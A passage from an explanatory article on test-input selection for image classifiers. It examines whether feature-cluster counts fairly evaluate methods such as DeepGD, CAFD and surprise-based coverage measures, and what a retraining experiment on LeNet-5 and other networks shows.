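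The shared features also make some comparisons between methods unfair. The 2021 study tested seven coverage measures, which describe how thoroughly a test set exercises the network's neurons, and found a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters in only 18 of 210 cases. None of these measures uses VGG-16, so geometric diversity had an advantage over them. DeepGD has a similar advantage over its rivals because it selects images partly by their diversity in VGG-16's features and is then scored on clusters of those features. This objection applies less to CAFD, which selects images mainly by the tested network's own outputs and by concepts from CLIP.

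The size of the test sets can matter even more than the features. Two of the seven measures describe how surprising the test images are compared with the training images. In the 2021 study, one of them had a significant positive correlation in three of 30 cases and the other in none. In *TEASMA*, both have correlations of at least 0.99 with the fault detection rate, probably because it compares subsets of many sizes, while the 2021 study compared sets of equal size. A larger subset contains more surprising images and also includes images from more clusters, whatever the clusters represent, so these high correlations don't support the idea that clusters are defects.

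The best evidence for DeepGD comes from a retraining test that doesn't count clusters. For each selection method, Aghababaeyan and colleagues added the 300 images it had selected to the training data, retrained the networks and measured their accuracy on rotated, blurred and otherwise altered copies of the test images. DeepGD's selection gave the largest gain for all six networks. Accuracy rose by 15.8 percentage points for the digit-reading LeNet-5, compared with 13.1 for the next best method, and by 6.9 points for the 12-layer network, compared with 5.4. Choosing diverse images therefore seems useful for retraining, but DeepGD could have produced the same gain by finding either more defects or more varied examples of the same ones.
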